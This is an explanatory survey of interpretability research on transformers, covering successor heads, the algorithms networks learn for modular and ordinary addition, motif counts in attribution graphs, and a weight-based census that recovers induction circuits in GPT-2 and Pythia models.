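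### From GPT-2 small to Llama-2 7B

Lan and colleagues repeated the search for components in Llama-2 7B and found three important heads. Head 5.25 detects ordered series, as head 4.4 does in GPT-2 small. Head 20.17 attends to the latest member of the series and has a successor score of 33.3%, against an average of 0.46%. Removing it from the circuits reduced performance by 57% on numerals, 40% on number words and 27% on months. The third head, 16.0, slightly resembles GPT-2 small's head 7.11, but its role is unclear.

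The evidence that the two models match comes from attention patterns, output scores and separate ablations in each. Nobody swapped components between the models. Llama-2 needed most of its MLPs, while one MLP was especially important in GPT-2 small. The prompts also differed, since those for Llama-2 contained only members of a series.

Further ablations in Llama-2 suggest that the same heads affect other tasks. Zeroing the 80 to 90 heads in any one of the three circuits ruined at least 96% of completions for series that rise in steps of 2, 3, 10 or 100, and at least 92% for two-digit addition and subtraction. Zeroing 100 random heads ruined 3% to 33%. But random heads are a weak control, because the circuit heads were chosen for their importance and some may matter for almost any text. In a more specific test, removing only heads 5.25, 16.0 and 20.17 ruined 37% of answers to questions such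 as which month comes nine months after August, compared with 13% for three random heads.

### Three claims about recurrence

The best-supported claim is that many models contain a head with the successor pattern in its weights. Such heads recur across model sizes and families, but GPT-2 Large has none. If it can continue a numbered list, it must do so another way, perhaps through its MLPs.

Evidence that models use successor heads to continue a series comes from ablations in only three models, Pythia-1.4B, GPT-2 small and Llama-2 7B. Xu's 2026 comparison includes the newer OLMo and OLMoE, but it does not establish whether other models do this, because it selected candidate heads by where they attend and not by what their OV matrices do. In Pythia 1B, the top candidate attended mostly to the token before the latest member of the series.

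There is little evidence that the surrounding circuit recurs. In both GPT-2 small and Llama-2 7B, a head that detects the series comes before one that promotes its next member, which suggests that the heads' roles and order recur. But Lan and colleagues traced connections only in GPT-2 small, and Hanna and colleagues studied the greater-than circuit only in that model. Path patching from head 5.25 to head 20.17 in Llama-2 would directly test whether the two models also share connections.

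## Modular addition and ordinary arithmetic

Researchers can't train a hundred copies of Llama-2 to see whether a head that detects ordered series forms in all of them, but they can run this kind of test on small networks that learn a single mathematical task. The usual task is modular addition, in which a network receives two whole numbers below some modulus and outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by that modulus. Hours on a clock work this way, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Every possible input and its correct answer are known, so researchers can check a proposed algorithm on all of them in each network they train.

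### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network takes "a b =" as input and predicts the answer at the equals sign. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got those right, but it failed on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

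The algorithm they found turns addition into rotation. For a modulus $P$ and a whole number $k$, called the frequency, let $w_k = 2\pi k/P$. The network then works in three steps:

1. The embedding places each input on a circle, with $a$ at the point $(\cos w_k a, \sin w_k a)$ and $b$ at $(\cos w_k b, \sin w_k b)$.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two points into the point for the sum. If $\alpha=w_k a$ and $\beta=w_k b$ are the two angles, its coordinates are

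$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\,\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\,\sin\beta,$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\,\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\,\sin\beta.$$

3. The output weights give each candidate answer $c$ the score

$$\cos w_k(a+b-c)=\cos w_k(a+b)\,\cos w_k c+\sin w_k(a+b)\,\sin w_k c.$$

The last step needs no multiplication of activations, because $\cos w_k c$ and $\sin w_k c$ are constants stored in the weights. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

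For example, 3 + 6 modulo 7 is 2. With $k=1$, each unit is a turn of about 51.4°, so 3 is at 154.3° and 6 is at 308.6°. Their cosines are −0.901 and 0.623, and their sines are 0.434 and −0.782. The product formulas give a cosine of −0.223 and a sine of 0.975, which is the point at 102.9°, or two units. The table shows the resulting scores and those for $k=2$.

| Candidate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
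|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| $k=2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to identify the right answer, but adding a second increases its lead over the best wrong answer from 0.38 to 1.60, because different wrong answers score highly at each frequency. A second frequency matters much more with a modulus of 113, where the best wrong answer at any single frequency scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer.

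The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five scores explained 95% of the variance in its logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made performance worse, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency.

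The circuit formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. Accuracy rose only afterwards, as training removed the weights that had memorised individual answers. Two networks can therefore contain the same circuit even though only one of them passes a given test.

### Strong and weak universality

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations in which doing any two in a row is equivalent to doing a single operation in the set, and every operation can be undone by one in the set. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another group, called $S_5$. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked in *A Toy Model of Universality* whether networks that learn different groups use the same algorithm.

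They proposed one based on what group theory calls representations. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each operation, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. The network looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiplies them and scores each candidate $c$ by

$$\text{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$. The trace is largest when the three operations cancel out, which happens when $c$ is the right answer. In modular addition, $\rho(a)$ is a rotation by the angle $w_k a$, and the trace is $2\cos w_k(a+b-c)$. The trigonometric algorithm is therefore a special case, with one representation for each frequency.

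Chughtai and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four random seeds each, and concluded that all the networks used this algorithm. The representations they used varied. Across 50 seeds of an MLP trained on $S_5$, a one-dimensional and a four-dimensional representation were the most common, but some networks learned others, and the number of representations also varied. Simpler representations tended to appear more often, with many exceptions. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than MLPs, even though they had more parameters.

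Chughtai and colleagues describe this mixed result by distinguishing two forms of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality means that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality means that models share common principles, but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. They found evidence for the weak form and against the strong one. Barez and colleagues draw a similar distinction, but between algorithms and representations.

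How much the variation matters depends on the group. With a prime modulus, a circuit at frequency $k$ is the circuit at frequency 1 with every number $t$ renamed $kt$, so two networks that use different frequencies differ almost only in how the numbers are labelled. Renaming the elements of $S_5$ cannot turn a one-dimensional representation into a four-dimensional one, so the results on $S_5$ are better evidence against strong universality than those on modular addition.

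### A second account of the same networks

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of MLP on $S_5$ and $S_6$, the groups of rearrangements of five and six objects. But they concluded that the network sorts rearrangements into classes and never multiplies matrices.

The classes are cosets. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the main one, such as the rearrangements that leave the first object where it is. It divides the whole group into equal-sized sets called its cosets. For example, sorting the 120 rearrangements by where they move the first object gives five cosets of 24.

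Suppose a neuron helps determine whether two successive rearrangements move an object from place 1 to place 5. The first rearrangement moves the object to some middle place, and the second fills place 5 from some middle place. The object ends in place 5 only if the two middle places are the same. The neuron can check this by adding two numbers. The first rearrangement contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for middle places 1 to 5, and the second contributes the same values with their signs reversed. If the first moves the object to place 2 and the second fills place 5 from place 2, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0, and the neuron does not fire. If the second fills place 5 from place 4 instead, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4, and the neuron fires.

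The neuron thus rules out one possibility when it fires. Its activation function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero, so the neuron also outputs zero for some mismatches, and a partner neuron with all signs reversed must detect those. The 25 pairs of starting and final places together identify every rearrangement in $S_5$. Networks also used other subgroups, and every network had at least two neurons that tracked whether the resulting rearrangement was even or odd.

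Stander and colleagues tested this account on 128 networks trained on $S_5$. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%, as expected if the output depends on whether the two contributions cancel. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which makes a neuron respond to mismatches of either sign. Although the networks had never trained with this function, their average loss fell from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

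They found no sign of stored matrices or matrix multiplication, except for the one-dimensional representation that tracks even and odd. They also showed that both algorithms predict similar logits, because the number of cosets that the right answer shares with a candidate correlates with the trace in the formula above. This is why the logits had seemed to support the matrix account.

The choice of account also affects how much networks seem to vary. For one subgroup, the symmetries of a pentagon, the neurons' activity concentrated on different representations in different runs. Under the matrix account these are different circuits, but Stander and colleagues point out that they behave identically. Some of the variation between seeds may therefore come from the choice of account.

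### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) claim in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks trained on the same sums can learn different algorithms. They compared two one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and used the trigonometric algorithm, which they call the Clock. The other had its attention fixed to weight both inputs equally, and used an algorithm they call the Pizza.

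The Pizza also places $a$ and $b$ on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them:

$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b)=\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line at half the angle of the sum. The network still has to double that angle, and absolute values can do this approximately, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t$. The score for candidate $c$ is then about

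$$\left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w_k(a+b-c).$$

The Clock algorithm must multiply a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$, which attention can do. The Pizza algorithm needs only averages and absolute values, which an MLP can compute with ReLU neurons.

The extra factor makes the Pizza less reliable when the inputs are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. In the example modulo 7 with $k=1$, the right answer to both 3 + 6 and 1 + 1 is 2, but it scores only 0.22 for 3 + 6, compared with 1 for 1 + 1. Using several circles with different frequencies helps, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another. The network with fixed attention got 32.8% of the sums right when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, and 91.4% when they kept three.

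They also compared the two formulas with that network's logits, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. In the network with ordinary attention, the correct answer's logit depended much less on the distance between the inputs.

To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained networks whose attention blended the ordinary and fixed kinds. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the learned algorithm switched sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Some networks seemed to use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

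Many networks used neither algorithm in a recognisable form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that met the researchers' strict test for circles. The others arranged numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which remain largely unexplained. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes circular structure as a robust pattern across studies of modular addition, citing Zhong and colleagues' work among others. That description fits the networks researchers have analysed most closely better than the full set they have trained.

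### Attempts to unify the accounts

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock, the Pizza and the coset circuits are versions of one procedure. They model this procedure on the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a problem with a large modulus into problems with smaller ones. For example, if a whole number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

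This works exactly only if the modulus is a product of suitable factors, and 59 and 113 are prime. The paper therefore uses approximate classes. With a modulus of 66, a neuron with frequency 11 responds identically to all numbers with the same remainder modulo 6, which form a coset. With a modulus of 67, no two numbers share a point on the neuron's circle, and the neuron is active for a range of numbers that are close together on the circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and several frequencies together identify the correct one.

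They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. With $m$ frequencies chosen at random and a modulus of $n$, the right answer's logit exceeds every other by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$ if

$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

For $n=113$, $\rho=0.9$ and $\delta=0.1$, the right-hand side is about 5.2, so six frequencies are enough. Nanda and colleagues' network used five. In experiments with many moduli, the number of frequencies did grow logarithmically.

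McCracken and colleagues also replaced the neurons of MLPs and transformers with fitted sine waves, and in many settings the networks kept 100% accuracy. The number of frequencies a network learns still depends on its depth and design. An MLP with one hidden layer and no trained embedding learns every available frequency, and the number available is about half the modulus. Adding a trained embedding or another layer reduces the number learned to a handful, and the researchers do not know why.

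The shared procedure is deliberately general. It requires several frequencies and neurons that respond to ranges of numbers, but it does not specify whether a network multiplies or averages its inputs. A Clock and a Pizza can both meet these requirements and still make different mistakes when researchers remove some of their circles. The extension to other groups is mostly a conjecture. Stander and colleagues' results on rearrangements support it, but McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the groups in between.

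An overlapping team, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), went further. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they argue that the networks thought to use the Clock algorithm never did. They grouped neurons by frequency and examined the combined inputs to each group, including in trained models that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the Clock and the Pizza model, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in these inputs, and the points formed the disc of midpoints expected from the Pizza algorithm. Across hundreds of further networks, the two designs were almost indistinguishable on this measure.

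An MLP that receives the two embeddings side by side clearly differed by keeping the two circles separate, which gives a four-dimensional arrangement shaped like the surface of a ring doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same family because adding the two circles together gives the disc.

This is strong evidence that the designs share an intermediate representation, but weaker evidence that they share everything else, since Zhong and colleagues had measured outputs and gradients and found substantial differences between their two example networks. The disagreement with Nanda and colleagues may also come partly from what each team measured. Nanda and colleagues fitted products of sines and cosines to the neurons' outputs, while the later work fitted simple sums of waves to their inputs. ReLU can create products from such sums, so both fits can be good. But Nanda and colleagues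 also found products in two of the attention heads, which come before the neurons, and those are hard to reconcile with the disc account.

The choice of mathematical tool can also hide a shared algorithm. Earlier analyses of modular multiplication found a dense mixture of all frequencies, which suggested a different method from the one used for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analysing the network with waves suited to addition. The paper instead rewrites each number as a power of a fixed base, which turns multiplication into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, or 5. When the numbers are rewritten this way, the embedding has only a few frequencies, as it does for addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features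 and the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating diffusion model that learned modular addition from pictures.

### Addition in language models

Language models learn ordinary arithmetic from text, and ordinary sums do not wrap around as modular sums do. A circle with ten positions cannot distinguish 5 from 15. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), propose that language models represent numbers as a helix, which combines circles with a straight line for the number's size. Their helix has nine parts, one for size and a sine and cosine for each of four periods (2, 5, 10 and 100). The period of 10 matches the last-digit features that Gould and colleagues found in the input to successor heads.

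In the model Kantamneni and Tegmark describe in most detail, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn the helices for $a$ and $b$ into one for $a+b$. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 and a few attention heads then read the answer from it. At some layers, the nine-part helix for the sum described the state at the last token better than a 27-dimensional general-purpose summary. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix for the sum in all three models they studied, and took this as compelling evidence that all three use the Clock.

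The helix for the sum is good evidence of how the models store the result, but not of how they compute it. The Pizza algorithm also produces the sine and cosine of the sum, and so would a model that looked up the answer in a memorised table and then encoded it as a helix. To show that the models use the Clock algorithm, one would have to find the products of sines and cosines in the layers that build the helix.

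Nikankin and colleagues, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), studied individual MLP neurons and described the model's arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". Each neuron responds to a simple pattern in the numbers and promotes answers that fit it. One neuron in layer 30, for example, responds to results from 4 to 6, and the numbers it promotes most are "5", "005" and "05". No single neuron does the sum, and the model produces the right answer because more of the active neurons promote it than any other answer.

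In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They used attribution graphs, which map how learned features influence one another on a single prompt, and found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, at roughly 92. The other works out the last digit exactly, with a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Together the paths give 95. The last-digit feature was also active when the text required a sum without writing one out, for example when the model had to work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number.

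The three accounts are largely compatible as descriptions of what the models represent. The helix's periods of 2, 5 and 10 carry the last digit, and its straight line and period of 100 carry the approximate size. Claude's parallel paths carry the same two kinds of information. A neuron that applies a threshold to a helix would respond to a range of results, or to every tenth result, and would look like a heuristic when examined alone.

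The accounts differ on how a model produces the sum. The Clock calculates it with one formula that works for any pair of angles. A feature for "6 plus 9" is an entry in a table, and a model needs a separate entry for each pair of digits it can handle. A bag of heuristics has no central calculation. Because the evidence comes from different models, each account could be right about the models it describes.

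A researcher could test whether the model uses the Clock or a table of digit pairs by setting the last-digit angle of $a$ halfway between the angles for 3 and 4, which no integer produces, and measuring the angle of the sum a few layers later. The Clock would shift the sum's angle by half a step, whereas a table would be more likely to jump to one neighbouring digit or produce a blend of the two.

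## Counting small wiring patterns

Induction circuits and circles of numbers are motifs in the functional sense. To find motifs in the statistical sense of Milo and colleagues, researchers need a fair random baseline and a sparser graph than a transformer's full graph of components. They can use either the graph of features active on a single prompt or the graph of the strongest connections in the model's weights.

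### How a motif count works

As in Milo and colleagues' work, the researcher counts each three-node pattern in the real graph and in many random graphs that preserve every node's number of incoming and outgoing edges. A z-score then expresses how far the real count is from the random ones:

$$z=\frac{N_{\text{observed}}-\text{mean of }N_{\text{random}}}{\text{standard deviation of }N_{\text{random}}}.$$

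The usual way to make a random graph is to shuffle the real one by swapping the ends of two edges at a time, so that A→B and C→D become A→D and C→B. After thousands of swaps, each node still has the same number of incoming and outgoing edges, but the connections are otherwise random.

If a graph contains 40 copies of a pattern, and its shuffled versions contain 12 on average with a standard deviation of 4, the z-score is (40 − 12)/4 = 7. If the shuffled counts follow a bell curve, a count this high would occur about once in 800 billion shuffles. A researcher who makes 1,000 shuffled graphs can confirm only that none of them reached 40.

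Z-scores also grow with the size of the graph. Ten separate copies of the same graph would contain 400 instances of the pattern. Shuffling each copy on its own would leave an expected 120, with a standard deviation of about 12.6. The z-score would be 22, although the wiring is no different. A higher score in a larger model therefore doesn't mean the pattern matters more there.

The result also depends on what the shuffle preserves. A transformer's edges run only from earlier components to later ones, so its graph can contain only four of the 13 connected three-node patterns. They are the chain (X→Y→Z), the fork (X→Y and X→Z), the join (X→Z and Y→Z) and the feedforward loop (X→Y, Y→Z and X→Z). A fair shuffle must also keep every edge running forward. Swapping the targets of an edge from layer 1 to layer 2 and an edge from layer 5 to layer 6 would create an edge from layer 5 back to layer 2,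 so the shuffle must reject that swap.

### The feedforward loop

A feedforward loop is coherent if the direct route from X to Z and the route through Y push Z in the same direction, and incoherent if they push it in opposite directions. Two negative edges in a row have a positive effect overall, so a loop can be coherent even if some of its edges are negative.

In a gene network, Y takes time to build up. If Z needs both X and Y, a brief burst of X ends before there is enough Y, and Z stays off. Milo and colleagues conjectured that the loop could filter out accidental signals this way. A transformer has no such delay, because each component computes its output once per token, and Z runs only after X and Y have finished.

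The loop could still have a function in a transformer. Suppose X adds 2 to the input of Z, Y adds 3, and Y also depends on things other than X. If Z becomes active only when its input exceeds 4, it needs both X and Y, and the loop checks that two conditions hold. If Z becomes active when its input exceeds 1, either X or Y is enough, and each route is a backup for the other. The wiring is the same in both cases, so a count of feedforward loops cannot distinguish them.

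### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a way to draw a graph of a model's computation on one prompt. Individual neurons make poor nodes for this purpose because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones:

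$$a^\ell=\text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^\ell),\qquad \hat y^\ell=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream, $a^\ell$ contains the activations of the features in layer $\ell$, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the estimate of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training penalises errors in the estimate and also penalises active features.

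The largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features. When Ameisen and colleagues used it in place of the MLPs, the model's top prediction stayed the same on about half of the test prompts. The test prompts were harder than average because the researchers left out those on which the model was more than 80% confident.

To study a single prompt, they correct the transcoder's remaining errors by adding the difference back in. They also freeze the attention weights and the divisors used in normalisation at their values from the original run. The output then matches the original model's exactly, and the input to each feature $t$, before the threshold, is a plain sum over everything earlier that affects it:

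$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

Each term in the sum is one edge of the attribution graph. If a source feature has an activation of 2 and its weight to the target is 1.5, the edge has a strength of 3. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes while reducing the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by only 20%.

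Freezing attention leaves parts of some motifs out of an attribution graph. The graph includes what a head copies from one position to another, but not why the head attended there. The main edge of the induction circuit runs from the previous-token head to the induction head's keys and only affects where the induction head attends, so an attribution graph cannot contain it. The graph also leaves out the effect of S-inhibition heads on the queries of name movers.

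Ameisen and colleagues found a likely example of this gap when the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" had almost no effect in the graph, and they suspect it mainly affected attention.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised this answer, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

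The graph has a path for the two-step route. Features for Dallas promote features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" promote a group that the researchers label "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" groups together promote "say Austin". The researchers formed each group by hand from several features with related meanings and similar roles.

To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited one group of features at a time in the real model by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but left the Texas features largely unchanged.

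They also took the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland. When they activated these in the Dallas prompt and inhibited the Texas features, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so the intermediate step evidently strongly influences the answer. The swap does not measure how much that step normally contributes, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate the California features.

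The graph also has positive edges that bypass Texas and run from the Dallas features to the Austin features. Lindsey and colleagues call this a coherent feedforward loop because both routes promote Austin. Texas and "say a capital" form similar loops, since each promotes the answer both directly and through "say Austin".

Feedforward loops also appear in the examples from the smaller 18-layer model. When it names Michael Jordan's sport, the features for Jordan promote "basketball" both directly and through other features related to basketball. When it writes "DAG", the features for each word have a direct edge to the answer as well as a longer path. We should expect such loops because any later feature, and the output itself, can read what an earlier feature wrote to the residual stream. The loops may reflect the architecture rather than anything particular to these tasks.

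Lindsey and colleagues observed this by inspecting graphs, without counting the loops or comparing them with random graphs. They also say their graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to present successful cases.

### Why counts on these graphs can mislead

Counting loops in attribution graphs is also difficult because several features often do nearly the same job. In the acronym example, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts, and all three promote the same later features. If three Dallas features each promote the same four Texas features, and all seven promote the same two Austin features, the graph contains 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 feedforward loops, which a person would describe as one. Shuffling the edges breaks up these groups of similar features, so the real graph could have far more loops than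 the random ones just because the transcoder split a concept into several features.

An unreviewed forum post from February 2026 counted three-node patterns in 99 attribution graphs and found more feedforward loops than expected in every one. It also describes cycles as significantly "depleted", which points to a problem with its random graphs. Attribution graphs cannot contain cycles. If the random graphs couldn't either, the mean and standard deviation of their cycle counts would both be zero, and the z-score would be undefined. A negative z-score means the shuffle created cycles, even though the post describes a shuffle that keeps edges pointing towards later layers.

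This error could inflate the result for feedforward loops. Of the eight ways to direct a triangle's edges, six make a feedforward loop and two make a cycle. In a real attribution graph, every triangle must be a feedforward loop. If a shuffle let edges point either way at random, only three-quarters of its triangles would be feedforward loops, so the real graph would seem to have an excess of them even if it had no more triangles than expected by chance. The post also compared three models, but on a single prompt, so it is not good evidence that the pattern recurs across models.

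In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin apply measures from neuroscience to a different kind of graph. They take 16,384 transcoder features from each MLP layer of two Gemma 3 models and link features in the same layer that tend to be active together. These graphs can show whether features form clusters, but not how they are wired, because features in the same layer cannot feed into one another and links based on joint activity have no direction.

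### A census of the weights

An attribution graph covers one prompt, but a model's weights are the same for every prompt. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) measures every possible connection between heads, MLP neurons, the embedding and the unembedding in seven models. These are three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M, and Pythia with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-2 small has 633 million such pairs, most of them pairs of neurons.

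For each pair, Wang computes a coupling coefficient,

$$C=\frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F},$$

where $W$ is the matrix with which the earlier component writes to the residual stream and $R$ the matrix with which the later one reads from it. For two heads, this is the composition score that Elhage and colleagues used for induction heads. For two neurons, it is the absolute cosine of the angle between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads.

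The square of the coefficient is a weighted average,

$$C^2=\sum_{k,l}p_k\,q_l\cos^2\theta_{kl}.$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the reader's total squared weight on its $k$th input direction, $q_l$ is the writer's share on its $l$th output direction, and $\theta_{kl}$ is the angle between those two directions. $C$ is high only if the directions the writer uses most line up with those the reader is most sensitive to.

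The null model rotates one component's directions at random while keeping their strengths. This serves the same purpose as shuffling edges while keeping each node's degree. In a residual stream of $d$ dimensions, the average of $C^2$ over all rotations is exactly $1/d$ for any two matrices. Wang also derives the standard deviation, so we can calculate a z-score for each pair without sampling.

The toy induction circuit with a four-dimensional residual stream had a K-composition score of 0.71, so its $C^2$ is 0.5. The chance level is 0.25, and for these matrices the standard deviation is 1/12. The z-score is therefore (0.5 − 0.25)/(1/12) = 3. The Q-composition score was zero, which gives a z-score of −3. A negative z-score means the later head reads less of the earlier head's output than expected by chance.

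In GPT-2 small, 55% of head pairs are at least two standard deviations above chance for K-composition, and 34% are at least two below. For V-composition, 25% are that far above chance and 65% are that far below. In a randomly initialised model, only 2% to 3% of pairs are that far from chance on either side. In two Pythia models, 61% to 84% of the Q- and K-composition scores were already above chance by training step 1,000. Scores well below chance mostly appeared later.

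So many pairs are far from chance that this null model cannot be used to identify the important connections. To select them, Wang compares each pair with other pairs of the same type, separated by the same number of layers, and sets a threshold meant to keep false discoveries to 5%. In GPT-2 small, 1,051 of the 28,512 possible connections between heads pass. Random rotation tests whether training has aligned a pair at all, while the comparison with similar pairs tests whether the pair is unusual for a trained model.

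### Finding the induction wiring

Wang then checked whether the map contains the known induction circuit. Head 4.11, a previous-token head in the indirect-object circuit, has the highest K-composition score with each of GPT-2 small's five main induction heads. Wang describes this as recovering the circuit blind, because the map does not depend on a prompt. The map correctly shows which head feeds the induction heads, but Wang had already identified those five from their attention patterns. A researcher who did not know about induction would not have known to look at them.

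An algorithm divided the same graph into five communities, groups of heads with more connections among themselves than expected from each head's total number of connections. One community has 30 heads, including all five induction heads and two of the three name movers. The division is only weak evidence of structure, because its quality score, called modularity, is 0.28, and standard approximations give about the same score for a random graph with as many heads and links.

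Ablation provides better evidence. Wang gave GPT-2 small a sequence of 128 random tokens followed by a repeat of the same sequence, and measured how much lower the model's loss was on the repeat. Replacing the outputs of all 30 heads in the community with their averages removed 94.7% of this advantage. Doing the same to random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%. Ablating just the five induction heads removed 60.8%, so the rest of the community must contribute too.

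Ablating the other 25 heads while leaving the induction heads intact eliminated 72.9%. Ablating only head 4.11, one of the 25, eliminated 1.9%, and ablating the remaining 24 eliminated 13.5%. The combined effect is much larger than the sum of the two, which suggests that some of the 24 can replace head 4.11 when it is missing. Removing one head at a time would have given little evidence that head 4.11 matters.

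Wang repeated the experiment in five more models. The table gives the share of the copying advantage that each ablation removed. Values above 100% mean the model did worse on the repeat than on the first pass. The controls for GPT-2 small differ slightly from those above because they use new random sets.

| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Whole community | Random heads, same layers | Random heads outside community |
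|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

The result is clear in GPT-2 small and medium, and fairly clear in Pythia-160M. In GPT-Neo, removing random heads did nearly as much damage, and Wang does not count this model as evidence. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 43% of all heads and fills so much of many layers that half the heads in the layer-matched control also came from it. This overlap helps explain why removing the control heads did so much damage. Removing heads from outside the community had little effect, but a group this large does little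 to identify which heads form the circuit.

GPT-2 medium and large lost less than 5% of their copying advantage without their five strongest induction heads, so both must have other heads that can perform the same function. Counting only the heads with the clearest attention pattern would greatly understate how much of each model can support induction.

### Potential wiring and actual use

The main limitation Wang lists is that the census measures which components could communicate rather than which ones do. A high coupling coefficient means the later component is sensitive to the directions the earlier one writes in. It doesn't show that the two are ever active at the same time, or that the later one uses the signal for any particular purpose. The coefficient also ignores scale, so a head whose output is always tiny can score as high as one whose output dominates the residual stream. For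 attention heads, what a connection carries also depends on where the earlier head attends, which varies with the prompt.

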